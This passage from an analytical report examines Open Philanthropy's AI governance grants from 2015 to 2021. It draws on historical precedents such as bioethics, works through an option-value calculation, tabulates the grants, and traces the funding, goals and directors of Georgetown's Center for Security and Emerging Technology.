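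His main finding was that most of the obvious methods "have been tried, and those methods often work". Funders had paid for workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and many of the fields had grown. He gave most attention to bioethics, the study of ethical questions in medicine and biology.

American doctors had long been the authorities on medical ethics, but they gave it little attention. In the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals over medical experiments raised questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers began working on these questions full-time. The Rockefeller Foundation gave substantial early support to the Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for a second at Georgetown, which had 20 full-time scholars within three years. By the time government commissions and courts needed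 advice in the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists had become the experts, and they had a lasting influence on the early laws and rulings.

In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did, and their instructors turned to a textbook by early members of the Georgetown institute because doctors had produced no alternative. Muehlhauser estimated that philanthropists and other early funders spent only $10 million to $20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s.

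This is much closer to what Open Philanthropy hoped to do in AI. The funders of bioethics could not have known which cases would reach the courts a decade later. But Muehlhauser thought they had been lucky, and they had also faced little competition for authority over medical ethics. In Europe, where medical societies had kept that authority, bioethicists had much less influence. He also noted that although the field gained great influence, people still dispute whether the result was good overall. Bioethicists of the time tended to be more cautious than doctors about new treatments, and such caution can lead to deaths.

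The environmental movement is an even clearer case of people using a law they had not planned for. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 came from Senator Henry Jackson, and the major environmental organisations had almost no part in it. They only later noticed that a vague passage, which had nearly been dropped from the bill, let them sue federal agencies that failed to study the environmental effects of their projects. Such lawsuits became one of the movement's most important tools, which it could not have used without lawyers.

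Other cases support a somewhat different strategy, which is to prepare for a crisis before it comes. Free-market economists spent decades developing their ideas before the economic troubles of the 1970s discredited the established ones. Milton Friedman, one of these economists, wrote that in a crisis "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". Richard Ngo applied this to AI in *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*. He expected that within a few decades AI less capable than people would cause some economic or political shock. He thought governments would then panic and turn to their advisers, so it would be very good if competent people already held those positions.

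Ngo was arguing with Ben Pace, who doubted that policy was a good place to look for large successes. Ngo's case also assumed that AI would develop gradually enough for a shock to come before machines overtook people. Friedman was talking about ideas. He wanted economists to "develop alternatives to existing policies", and they knew fairly clearly which policies they wanted. If advisers are in place when a crisis comes but have nothing to recommend, officials will take up somebody else's ideas. Ngo acknowledged that his side did not know what governments should do, but he thought this made policy research more valuable.

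The American conservative legal movement is a partial exception. Its members knew roughly what they opposed, but their doctrine kept changing. Over decades of debate, they replaced judicial restraint with the theory that judges should follow the framers' original intent, then settled on original meaning instead. Meanwhile, the movement's funders paid for seminars, student groups and professorships. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended the law professor Henry Manne's economics seminars. Steven Teles, whose history of the movement Muehlhauser relied on, credited its funders with backing a range of projects and learning from the results.

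These are useful precedents, but Muehlhauser's investigation was deliberately quick. He read or skimmed more than 50 books and wanted to spend less than ten hours on the legal movement. Fields with a good written record are also more likely to have succeeded. He did include two that stayed small, cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom with tiny machines). Advocates of both had appealed to the public before doing much technical work and had been rude about neighbouring sciences. He was unsure whether this held them back, since the ideas themselves may not work. Rich businesses promoted free-market economics because they stood to gain from it, and a movement to prevent future AI catastrophes would have fewer natural backers of that kind.

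### What the option is worth

Here is an invented example of the argument; none of its numbers come from Open Philanthropy. Suppose a policy is equally likely to be worth +100 units or −100 units to society. Campaigning for it today has an expected value of zero, because the possible benefit and the possible harm cancel out. Now suppose there is a 40% chance that people learn in time which it is. If the policy proves good, trained people and respected institutions add ten percentage points to the chance that a government adopts it. If it proves bad, or nobody finds out, they leave it alone. The capacity then has an expected gain of

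0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 2 units.

AI governance capacity is worth paying for if it costs less than its option value, which is what economists call the value of being able to do something later without having to do it. That value depends on people holding back when they don't know which policy is right.

Suppose instead that they promote the policy anyway in the other 60% of cases, and that it then has a 60% chance of doing harm. Their influence still adds ten percentage points to the chance of adoption. Those cases contribute

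0.6 × 0.1 × (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100) = −1.2 units,

and the total gain falls to 0.8. If the chance of harm were two in three, nothing would be left. The odds could well be worse than even, because the people most eager to act are often those who have overestimated the benefits. But experience might also improve their judgement. With a 40% chance of harm, acting early would do good on average and the total would rise to 3.2.

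The people a funder supports might recommend policies before they know whether those policies would help. A congressional aide whose senator has to vote on a bill can't keep saying that the question needs more research, and a think tank that never recommends anything will struggle to keep its audience. So when it's unclear whether a policy would help or harm, it's also unclear whether funding people who might later promote it would. A funder can reduce this risk by choosing cautious people, but it has little control over what they do ten years later.

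However, the example leaves out the good such people could do by opposing bad policies. If they also cut the chance of someone else's policy passing by ten percentage points whenever they knew it was bad, the gain with restraint would double to 4 units. This matters because Karnofsky originally hoped for institutions that could tell governments not to act.

### Would late arrivals do as well?

Building early is worthwhile only if people cannot build the same capacity once the policy is clear. Suppose a rush of hiring at that point could supply seven of the ten percentage points. Early spending would then add only three, and the gain with restraint would fall from 2 units to 0.6.

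In 2020 some effective altruists proposed using COVID-19 to test the value of early preparation. They suggested asking whether governments had called on people who had spent years preparing for such a disaster, and whether others could have done as much by switching to the subject when it struck. *Tara Kirk Sell on COVID-19 misinformation, who's done well and badly*, an interview by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, contains one relevant case. Sell, a public health researcher, worked on a project that almost closed in December 2019, just as the virus was starting to spread. The project then received new funding and was able to respond quickly.

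This is some evidence that an existing team can move faster than one starting from nothing. It doesn't show that any official made a better decision as a result, and we can't tell from one project how well newcomers would have done. It does illustrate how hard it is to keep a team ready for a crisis of unknown date, since somebody has to keep paying for it in the quiet years and the money can run out just before it is needed.

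### Drift, and answers that never come

The people a funder trains can also lose interest in the original purpose or find better uses for their skills. If half of them do, and the rest show restraint, the gain in the example falls from 2 units to 1. The conservative legal movement had this problem with its first public-interest law firms. They relied on local businessmen, who generally abandoned their principles when those principles conflicted with profits.

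People can leave an institution and still serve its purpose, though. Dafoe moved from GovAI to Google DeepMind, an AI company. He told 80,000 Hours that he could do more from inside, where he understood the decisions better and could advise more of the people making them. On his own model, an asset should move to where it can do more. A critic might reply that a company's employee is less free to recommend rules the company dislikes. If both are right, the value of the move depends on whether the company or the government makes the decisions that matter.

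The weakest step in the argument is probably the hope that people will learn which policies are good. Muehlhauser wrote in 2021 that several people, himself included, had spent years on such research without clearly improving matters. He thought a few projects had made small advances, such as work on AI forecasting and on the computer chip supply chain. In the example, if people act without knowing which policies are good and face a 60% chance of harm, capacity does more harm than good when the chance of learning the answer in time is below about 29%.

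Muehlhauser would reply that capacity itself improves that chance, which is why he wanted most would-be strategy researchers to work in government or at an AI company first. Events may also make it clearer which of several possible futures is arriving. This is plausible, and it makes the four steps less sequential. Good placements might therefore be worth funding as research, even if none of the people placed ever gets a bill passed.

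### The cost of delay

Meanwhile, other people keep making policy. The commenter klevanoff, who warned Flynn in September 2017 that delay had downsides, pointed out that China had recently released a national AI strategy and that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had started an AI programme and was hiring. klevanoff argued that if people worried about catastrophe stayed silent, governments would adopt less carefully considered policies from somebody else.

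The objection is also that waiting loses influence as well as time. Advisers gain influence partly by giving advice, and officials tend to return to those who spoke early. Early advisers can also shape how officials first think about a subject, for example as a matter of safety or of military advantage. On this view, building credibility before making recommendations is a mistake, because making recommendations is one of the main ways to become credible.

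This is a good argument against complete silence, which Open Philanthropy was not asking for. The 2020 post said much of the work it funded would deal with "more immediate, tractable issues", as long as this had a decent chance of improving the outcome of transformative AI. Grantees could advise on such issues and become known in Washington without first deciding whether AI development should speed up or slow down. The objection is stronger for the larger questions. If governments settle those early, there is less chance of learning the answer in time, and the option loses value however well the funder has prepared.

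klevanoff also disagreed with Flynn that the danger of mistakes was a reason to wait. Making the reversible ones early, klevanoff thought, would let advocates learn from them while the consequences were still small. Which of them is right depends on the policy, and a reporting requirement, for example, is fairly easy to drop. klevanoff admitted that advocates may not know in advance which steps they can take back, and suggested that this would be worth researching.

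## Which AI governance grants did it make from 2015 to 2021?

By December 2020 Open Philanthropy had made 37 grants that it hoped would improve AI governance. Among the grants devoted mainly to AI governance, about 90% of the money went to CSET. Most of the others were small and paid for research, seminars or outreach to officials. A few supported specific aims, chiefly better ways of testing AI systems.

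Muehlhauser listed all 37 grants in a footnote to Open Philanthropy's 2020 post and guessed what share of each had supported governance. He put 22 above 90%, four between 35% and 90%, and 11 below 35%. The 15 grants in the two lower groups mostly went to organisations with wider purposes, such as OpenAI, 80,000 Hours and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks.

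The other 22 grants show more clearly what Open Philanthropy wanted from governance. It made one in 2016, three each in 2017 and 2018, one in 2019 and 14 in 2020. Muehlhauser wrote that spending varied greatly from year to year, depending on how much time staff had and which opportunities they happened to find.

### The grants and their sizes

The table lists 16 of the 22 grants, then two more from 2021. CNAS is the Center for a New American Security. The last column uses the four purposes Muehlhauser set out in the 2020 post.

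| Year | Recipient | Amount | What it paid for | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | UCLA School of Law | $1,536,222 | Fellowship, research and meetings | Research |
| 2017 | Yale, for Allan Dafoe | $299,320 | Global politics of AI | Research |
| 2017 | CNAS, for Richard Danzig | $260,000 | Report, workshop and speeches | Training and advice |
| 2018 | Oxford, for Dafoe | $429,770 | Global politics of AI | Research |
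| 2018 | Wilson Center | $400,000 | Policy seminars | Training and advice |
| 2018 | CNAS, for Danzig | $400,352 | Outreach to officials | Training and advice |
| 2019 | CSET | $55,000,000 | Launch of the think tank | Training and advice |
| 2020 | WestExec | $540,000 | Report on testing military AI | Accepted goal |
| 2020 | Wilson Center | $496,540 | Additional seminars | Training and advice |
| 2020 | GovAI | $450,000 | Visiting researchers | Research |
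| 2020 | Wilson Center | $368,440 | Renewal of the seminars | Training and advice |
| 2020 | CNAS, for Paul Scharre | $116,744 | Projects on AI and security | Research |
| 2020 | Stanford University | $67,000 | Planning work on AI accidents | Research |
| 2020 | RAND, for Andrew Lohn | $30,751 | Planning work on AI assurance | Accepted goal |
| 2020 | CNAS, for Scharre | $24,350 | Planning work on AI governance | Research |
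| 2020 | Andrew Lohn | $15,000 | Paper on robustness | Accepted goal |
| 2021 | GovAI | $2,537,600 | Research and a talent pipeline | Field-building |
| 2021 | Wilson Center | $291,214 | Pilot training programme | Training and advice |

Open Philanthropy made 16 grants through 2020, totaling $60.4 million. CSET received $55 million of that, or 91%, while the nine grants made in 2020 totaled only $2.1 million. CSET received further support in 2021.

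The other six of the 22 grants went to MIT, for Neil Thompson's research on trends in computing; George Mason University, for the economist Robin Hanson; the World Economic Forum; the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a defence and foreign policy think tank; RHGM, an advisory firm whose partners include the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and people preparing for careers in AI policy. The totals here exclude these six, so the actual totals are somewhat higher.

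Some of the broader grants probably also funded a good deal of governance work. In 2018 Open Philanthropy committed $12.3 million to the Future of Humanity Institute for work on AI, biosecurity and large questions about humanity's future. Muehlhauser estimated that less than 35% of this was for governance, or up to about $4.3 million. His guess for OpenAI implies another $10.5 million to $27 million. Adding both to the $60.4 million gives roughly $71 million to $92 million for governance by the end of 2020, with most of the spread due to the OpenAI guess.

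The published list may also be incomplete. The consultancy WestExec worked under a contract, and Open Philanthropy noted on the project's page that it typically did not publish pages for contracts. It may therefore have paid other consultants for governance work without announcing it.

### What the money was for

The 2020 post gave four purposes for the governance grants:

- research on how AI may develop and which intermediate goals would help;
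- research and advocacy for goals that Open Philanthropy had already come to favour;
- field-building;
- better training and advice for governments, companies and others.

Muehlhauser gave examples of grants for each purpose but did not classify the whole list. If the 16 grants are sorted by main purpose, seven were for research into which goals to pursue ($2.9 million), three were for advancing goals already accepted ($0.6 million), and six were for training and advice ($56.9 million, or $1.9 million without CSET). Excluding CSET, research received the most money.

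None of the 16 grants has field-building as its main purpose, even though Open Philanthropy put so much weight on it. This is partly because the scholarships are among the six grants not counted in the total. The purposes also overlap. Muehlhauser named GovAI as an example of both research and field-building, and the UCLA grant, described in Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*, paid for a fellowship as well as research and meetings on advanced AI. Many grants were probably meant to produce both useful work and experienced people.

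UCLA received the largest grant in the table up to 2020 apart from CSET's. In the same Open Philanthropy post, Muehlhauser gave examples of governance work he had found helpful, including the Wilson Center's seminars and writing by Danzig, Scharre, Lohn and the WestExec team, all of which had cost less. He named nothing from UCLA, but since these were only examples, the omission is weak evidence that the UCLA grant disappointed him.

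Muehlhauser did not investigate all of these grants himself. Helen Toner handled the UCLA grant and the first Danzig grant, Claire Zabel handled the second Danzig grant, and Nick Beckstead handled the 2018 grants to Oxford. Open Philanthropy set the amount of GovAI's 2020 grant by combining the judgments of a committee. Muehlhauser's writings from 2020 and 2021 are therefore a better guide to the later grants than to the earliest ones.

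### How much went to security institutions?

A recipient counts here as a security institution if it is a think tank, university centre, advisory firm or government office that works mainly on defence, intelligence or foreign policy. Open Philanthropy did not publish such a classification, and some cases are debatable.

CNAS clearly qualifies, since Good Ventures' *CNAS — Technological Risks and National Security* describes it as a think tank focused on American national security. CSET, WestExec, RHGM, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation clearly qualify too. The Wilson Center covered global affairs in general, and RAND studies health and education as well as defence, but both count here because foreign policy and defence were their best-known subjects.

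Under this rule, security institutions received 13 of the 22 grants, or 59%. If the Wilson Center and RAND are not counted as security institutions, the number falls to nine, or 41%.

Security institutions received $57.7 million of the $60.4 million, or 95%, almost entirely because of the grants to CSET. They received half of the $5.4 million that went elsewhere, or about a quarter if the Wilson Center and RAND are not counted as security institutions. If the total also includes estimated funding for governance work at OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute, security institutions' share falls to between 60% and 80%.

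Open Philanthropy made one very large grant to a security think tank and divided its smaller grants fairly evenly between security institutions and everyone else. The number of grants alone doesn't show how concentrated the spending was, but the 95% figure makes the smaller grants look more military than they were.

### Allan Dafoe, from Yale to GovAI

Open Philanthropy first funded Dafoe's research on the global politics of AI in 2017, when he was an assistant professor of political science at Yale. The money covered two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences. It also contributed to his salary, relocation and health insurance while he did part of the work at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

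The following year Open Philanthropy recommended £323,646 for Oxford to continue the same research. GovAI began within the institute in 2018, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, and Dafoe became its director. The Future of Life Institute also supported him, and its *Governance of AI Programme* records a separate grant of $276,000. It justified the project on the grounds that advanced AI would require new institutions and that few academics were studying how to design them.

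By 2020 Open Philanthropy was paying for a research group as well as for Dafoe's own work. GovAI planned to use that year's $450,000 grant to host two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher. Its publications in 2020 included *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which Dafoe wrote with researchers at DeepMind and others. GovAI also expected to open applications for a fellowship in spring 2021 and invited newcomers to the field to get in touch.

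GovAI became independent of the institute in June 2021. The next grant, which Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2023)* dates to December, was more than five times as large as the one in 2020. Open Philanthropy said the grant would support research and "a talent pipeline for those interested in entering the field".

Open Philanthropy gave Dafoe and GovAI about $3.7 million from 2017 to 2021, without requiring Dafoe to deliver a policy in return. The early grants show how a funder can build an institution gradually, by backing one scholar and increasing its support as colleagues join him. But the institution can then depend heavily on that scholar, as GovAI found when Dafoe left for Google DeepMind.

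### The Wilson Center's seminars

In 2018, Open Philanthropy first paid the Wilson Center, a non-partisan forum in Washington for research and debate on global issues, for a series of in-depth AI policy seminars. By late 2020, the seminars were reaching congressional and executive branch staff and some members of Congress.

Open Philanthropy said it made the first grant because the seminars could inform decisions in Washington and help "identify and empower influential experts", which it called a key component of its AI policy strategy. For the first reason, Good Ventures wrote that the seminars could "help raise the salience of AI policy" among policymakers. Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (February 2020)* repeated this wording for the renewal.

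This aim is surprising because in 2016 Karnofsky had worried that more attention to AI risk might lead to premature regulation. Perhaps Open Philanthropy thought attention was safer when paired with some technical education. Officials who have heard from experts over several weeks may be less likely to support a badly designed law than those who have only read alarming headlines. But they may also be more likely to support a law of some kind, so the seminars did not completely avoid sign uncertainty.

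The Wilson Center later called the programme the AI Lab. Its *Artificial Intelligence Lab* describes one series for congressional staff and another for executive branch staff, mostly at mid to senior level. Each series included networking events, and participants who attended at least five of a lab's six sessions joined an alumni network that offered private briefings, workshops and study trips. The Wilson Center admitted only US government staff and said applicants should want a career shaping national security policy.

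The format suited a funder that did not yet have policies to recommend. But the organisers still had to choose speakers and topics, and those choices could influence what participants came to see as reasonable.

Open Philanthropy made two more grants in 2020, one of them for additional seminars that it wanted the Wilson Center to organise. The programme then moved further towards training. Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program*, which reproduces the text of the grant page, records the training pilot. In January 2022, less than a year later, Open Philanthropy recommended another $2 million over two years. This was more than its previous four grants to the Wilson Center combined, so it was presumably pleased with the earlier work. Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program (2022)* gives the ultimate goal as increasing policymakers' access to technical expertise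 on AI.

### Danzig and Scharre at CNAS

The grants to CNAS depended more on individuals. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, had already drafted a manuscript on the dangers that advanced technology posed for the US government. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant let him revise and publish it, host a workshop and give about four speeches.

The result was *Technology Roulette*, a report for the national security community on the risk of losing control of advanced technologies. The next year Open Philanthropy paid for him to keep presenting his ideas to American officials and to present them to security leaders abroad. He could reach people who might ignore a philosopher from Oxford, and he already had a message that Open Philanthropy wanted them to hear.

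Muehlhauser rated both grants as more than 90% AI governance, which seems rather high because the manuscript also dealt with biosecurity and cybersecurity. The two grants came to only $660,352, so this doesn't affect the overall totals much.

In 2020, Open Philanthropy supported Paul Scharre, a CNAS researcher who writes about military AI. It first gave CNAS a planning grant to explore possible AI governance projects, and the footnote appears to list this grant under his name. It then made a larger grant for his projects on AI and security but did not describe them further.

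Open Philanthropy also gave planning grants that year to RAND and Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. According to Longterm Wiki's *Center for International Security and Cooperation — AI Accident Risk*, the Stanford grant was for exploring projects on AI accidents in the context of technology competition. All three planning grants were below $70,000. They were a cheap way to deal with a shortage of good projects, because people who knew the subject could suggest some before Open Philanthropy committed more money.

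Open Philanthropy also gave CNAS $101,187 for a working group on military AI. This grant is not on the 2020 list, so it probably came later. The group was to bring together experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe for 18 months to study confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to avoid miscalculation and conflict, such as agreeing to notify each other before testing certain autonomous weapons. This aim was much more specific than teaching officials about AI, although the group still had to work out which measures would be useful.

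### The case for high assurance

The portfolio's clearest specific aim was what Muehlhauser called "high assurance" in advanced AI systems. Open Philanthropy wanted more work on how to achieve it and wanted people to understand how difficult that was.

Assurance means having good grounds for believing that a system will behave acceptably. Engineers want high assurance for systems whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft controls. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explained that the classical approach requires near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, and that this is considered infeasible for machine learning. Engineers can read the rules in a conventional program, but a neural network consists of millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can easily tell from them what the network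 will do in a new situation.

Testing cannot fully make up for this. If a system has a probability *p* of failing on each use, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an engineer to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, this chance must be no more than 5%, which requires about 3/*p* tests without a failure. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses would therefore take about three million flawless tests. Even then, the result applies only if the tests resemble the conditions of actual use.

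Andrew Lohn examined this problem with two small grants from Open Philanthropy. The first went to RAND for his exploratory research on the state of AI assurance methods, and the second went directly to him for a paper on robustness in safety-critical systems. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), Lohn argued that even celebrated image and speech recognition systems fail far more often than regulators normally allow in critical equipment. They do so even when the inputs resemble the training data, and they perform worse as inputs become less familiar. He proposed designing systems that remain safe when an AI component fails, and working harder to measure and improve performance on unfamiliar inputs.

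WestExec received 36 times as much as Lohn did for his paper. Its contract was to produce and distribute a report on how the Defense Department should test, evaluate, verify and validate deep learning systems. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether a system built to that specification will do what its users need. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official and co-founder of WestExec, wrote the report, *Building Trust through Testing* (2020), with two colleagues. They argued that the department had to adapt its existing testing process to machine learning, and they recommended a coordinating body in the Office of the Secretary of Defense and more investment in research on testing.

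Open Philanthropy funded these specific requests to a government department in the same year that Muehlhauser said he had no concrete list of intermediate goals. The two are consistent, since he could favour a few goals without having a settled list. But Open Philanthropy's position was less neutral than the phrase "capacity-building" might suggest.

Muehlhauser did not explain in the post why this goal passed when so many others failed. One plausible reason is that knowing whether a system is safe seems useful whether AI progress is fast or slow. Generals might also be more cautious about relying on systems they do not understand if they knew how hard it is to tell whether those systems are safe. But better testing could remove an obstacle to military AI and lead the Pentagon to deploy more of it sooner. Open Philanthropy seems to have judged that the safety benefits were larger.

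Open Philanthropy continued to support this work after 2021. In February 2022, according to Good Ventures, it recommended $309,441 for a study of machine learning in safety-critical systems by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The National Academies asked the study's committee which research investments were needed and how to measure the cost of failures. The committee's terms allowed it to publish findings and conclusions but not recommendations.

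## What was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology funded to do?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) was funded to give American policymakers good technical advice on AI and security before anyone knew which decisions they would face. Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million over five years without a list of policies to promote. Planning sessions began in 2018, according to CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Muehlhauser announced the grant in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* on February 28, 2019.

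Muehlhauser investigated this grant, and Open Philanthropy published an unusually detailed account of its reasons for making it. CSET's staff reviewed the account before publication, so it probably omits Open Philanthropy's frankest opinions of them.

### The case for good advice

Open Philanthropy expected more demands for government action on AI but could not foresee the details, so it wanted to improve the advice officials received "over the long run".

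This applied the general case for building capacity to a single institution. It also seemed to offer a way around sign uncertainty (not knowing whether a policy would help or harm), at least for a funder more confident in well-informed officials than in any particular policy.

The forecast soon looked right. Congress had created a National Security Commission on AI in 2018, and President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI 17 days before CSET's launch. In the launch press release, which Dataversity republished in part, CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, said that demand for policy analysis of AI had "grown much faster than the supply".

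CSET had no bills to promote, but its funder, Open Philanthropy, hoped it would change what national security officials worried about. Open Philanthropy agreed with Danzig that these officials often cared too much about technological superiority, and it wanted them to take accidents and "emergent effects" more seriously. Emergent effects are dangers that come from a whole system rather than any one part of it, such as an arms race or a first strike by a country that fears it will soon lose the ability to strike.

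Open Philanthropy called the grant "the best chance we can expect to see for some time" to fill one of the most important gaps it knew of. It said the grant was large partly because a new centre needs a long commitment. A think tank with money for only a year or two would probably have struggled to recruit senior people from secure government jobs.

### The goals and the founding team

CSET had three main goals:

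- to assess how AI and related technologies were developing around the world, particularly in countries that interested American policymakers;
- to write reports and give briefings for those policymakers, with "practical policy options";
- to prepare staff, students and others for important policy jobs.

For the first goal, CSET needed people who could read foreign sources and analyse large amounts of data. William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's open-source branch, which works from public material. Dewey Murdick had managed research programmes for the intelligence agencies and data analysis for the Department of Homeland Security. Helen Toner had just been living in Beijing, studying Chinese AI. By the end of 2023, CSET had translated 510 documents, most of them Chinese.

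The other founders knew more about how governments make decisions. Michael Sulmeyer had worked on cyber policy and arms control at the Pentagon. Jamie Baker had been a judge on the military's highest court for 15 years and had served on the National Security Council staff. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor, studied how states use cyber operations. People with these backgrounds could tell which options were legal and practical, and they probably got a hearing at the Pentagon that unknown researchers would not have.

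Open Philanthropy did not assign the founders to goals in this way, but the fit is fairly clear. It is less clear who would supply deep knowledge of AI itself. In the biographies Open Philanthropy published, only Murdick had led machine learning research. The founders were stronger on security than on AI, although CSET later hired more technical staff.

### Why so much depended on Matheny

Open Philanthropy did not tell the think tank what to recommend, so it had to trust the judgement of Matheny, who ran it. He had directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research organisation of the US intelligence agencies, and he sat on the new national commission on AI.

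He also shared much of Open Philanthropy's outlook. He had spent years in global health and co-founded New Harvest, a research institute for growing animal products from cells. Open Philanthropy believed that he wanted to do as much good as possible at a given cost and was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology. It thought he combined these qualities with government experience "to a unique degree". Longtermists were scarce, and probably very few people with similar concerns had ever run an intelligence agency's research arm.

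Open Philanthropy checked Matheny's reputation with leaders in defence, intelligence and policy, but spoke to them on background and did not name them. Founders Pledge's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a recommendation written for donors, also gave his abilities as the main reason to support CSET. This is not a very independent check, because Founders Pledge relied on Open Philanthropy's research and disclosed that it had received unrelated grants from Open Philanthropy.

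Toner was another link between the two organisations. She had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy before becoming CSET's first director of strategy. Open Philanthropy disclosed her old job when it published the grant. Her move made it easier for the funder to trust CSET without giving it instructions, but it also made CSET less of an outsider than its security credentials suggested.

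### Was the advice premature?

Open Philanthropy's first reservation was that it might be too early to give useful advice. CSET mostly avoided this problem by starting with narrower questions. It planned to spend its first two years on national competitiveness, flows of talent and knowledge, and how AI relates to other technologies, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Researchers can find out where AI scientists train and work without knowing when transformative AI will arrive.

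Officials wanted help with some nearer-term questions almost immediately. CSET researchers took part in workshops while the Defense Department was drafting the principles for its own use of AI that it published in early 2020. One principle called for responsible deployment, and another stressed reliability, safety and security. The supporting documents listed two members of CSET as consultants. Founders Pledge took this as some evidence of CSET's standing, but found no detailed analysis of what CSET contributed or how valuable the principles were.

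The reservation looks more reasonable for CSET's work on computing power. CSET's researchers found in *AI and Compute* that growth in the computing power used for AI models was slowing. They later surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and concluded that "the main resource is the human". CSET (2023) presented these findings in its annual report as a challenge to the popular assumption that progress requires ever more computing power.

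Buchanan had come to a rather different view before he joined the White House in 2021. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he said events had confirmed his belief in the "centrality of computing power to AI development". He was judging his own prediction, and the two views are partly compatible, since a laboratory can be short of good researchers even while progress in the field depends on computing power. But an official who had relied only on CSET's findings would probably have underestimated how much computing power would matter.

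CSET has since moved closer to the questions that first interested Open Philanthropy. In the summer of 2025 it held a closed workshop on AI systems that automate AI research. In CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), Toner wrote that insiders discussed this constantly but policymakers hardly did. Experts at the workshop disagreed strongly, and CSET tried to map where they agreed, where they really differed and what data might help. Their disagreement shows that some of the uncertainty of 2019 remained six years later.

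### Did CSET bring on early regulation?

Little evidence suggests that CSET caused the premature regulation Open Philanthropy had feared. Political interest surged after ChatGPT's release, almost four years after CSET's launch, and CSET itself attributed the surge to ChatGPT. CSET's staff were then well placed to respond. In 2023 they gave more than 300 briefings and testified eight times, and Murdick told a Senate subcommittee how Congress could act immediately on the risks of AI.

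CSET most clearly claims to have influenced government subsidies for chip factories and limits on trade and investment with China. None of these is a safety rule for AI developers. However, Open Philanthropy had worried about "heavy government involvement" in general, not just regulation, and controls on which countries may buy AI chips could well count as heavy involvement. The claims of influence come from CSET's annual reports, which are written partly for donors.

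### What happened when Matheny left?

The third reservation came true within about two and a half years. Open Philanthropy had written that if Matheny left, it would need to reconsider its support for CSET's future plans and its "alignment" with them. He still led CSET when Good Ventures recorded a second grant in January 2021. By August, Murdick was the director. Matheny had gone to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Longterm Wiki. (The wiki gets the size of CSET's first grant wrong, so it is not a source to lean on for details, but the other records fit a departure in 2021.)

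Open Philanthropy then increased its support. Its August 2021 grant came to about $13 million a year for three years, on top of what remained of the first grant, which had averaged $11 million a year. If it did reconsider, it was evidently satisfied. The new director, Murdick, had been on the founding team.

He told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and that the new money was a "validation" of CSET's work. The renewal is good evidence that Open Philanthropy was satisfied, but much weaker evidence that CSET had improved the prospects for transformative AI, which neither organization could measure.

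Murdick ran CSET until September 2025, when Toner succeeded him, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). Georgetown University's *Helen Toner* now lists her as executive director, without the "interim". All three directors have therefore come from the group that started CSET in 2019.

### How $55 million became more than $100 million

Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to CSET that together explain the total CSET has reported:

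| Date | Amount | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55,000,000 | Five years | Launch |
| January 2021 | $8,000,000 | Not stated | General support |
| August 2021 | $38,920,000 | Three years | General support |
| Probably 2021 | $3,330,000 | Three years | Study of risky biological research |

In August 2021, CSET announced that Open Philanthropy had increased its grant by $42 million, which brought CSET's total funding to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists $38.92 million for that month. The remaining $3 million or so is most likely the biology grant, which Open Philanthropy made from its biosecurity programme to study research that could help people or be used for harm. The two grants add up to $42.25 million.

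The original $55 million and the $42 million add up to only $97 million, so CSET must also have counted the $8 million from January 2021. All four grants total $105.25 million. Of this, $101.92 million came from Open Philanthropy's AI programme, and the rest was the biology grant.

### Who pays for it now?

Open Philanthropy is not on the list of CSET's 2025 donors. The two largest donors were Craig Falls, an individual, and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, with at least $1 million each. Eric Schmidt, the NobleReach Foundation, the Smith Richardson Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation each gave between $100,000 and $999,999. Apple, the contractor Leidos, the chip company Nvidia and Danzig each gave less.

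These gifts total at least $2.4 million, based on the bottom of each band on the list. The true figure could be far higher because the top band has no upper limit. Open Philanthropy's grants averaged about $15 million a year from 2019 through 2025, and CSET may still be spending some of that money.

CSET said in its 2023 report that it would diversify its funding. This must have been slow, since few foundations give on Open Philanthropy's scale. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University For The Center For Security And Emerging Technology* records a 12-month grant of $275,000 in October 2024, about 2% of what Open Philanthropy's August 2021 grant provided each year.

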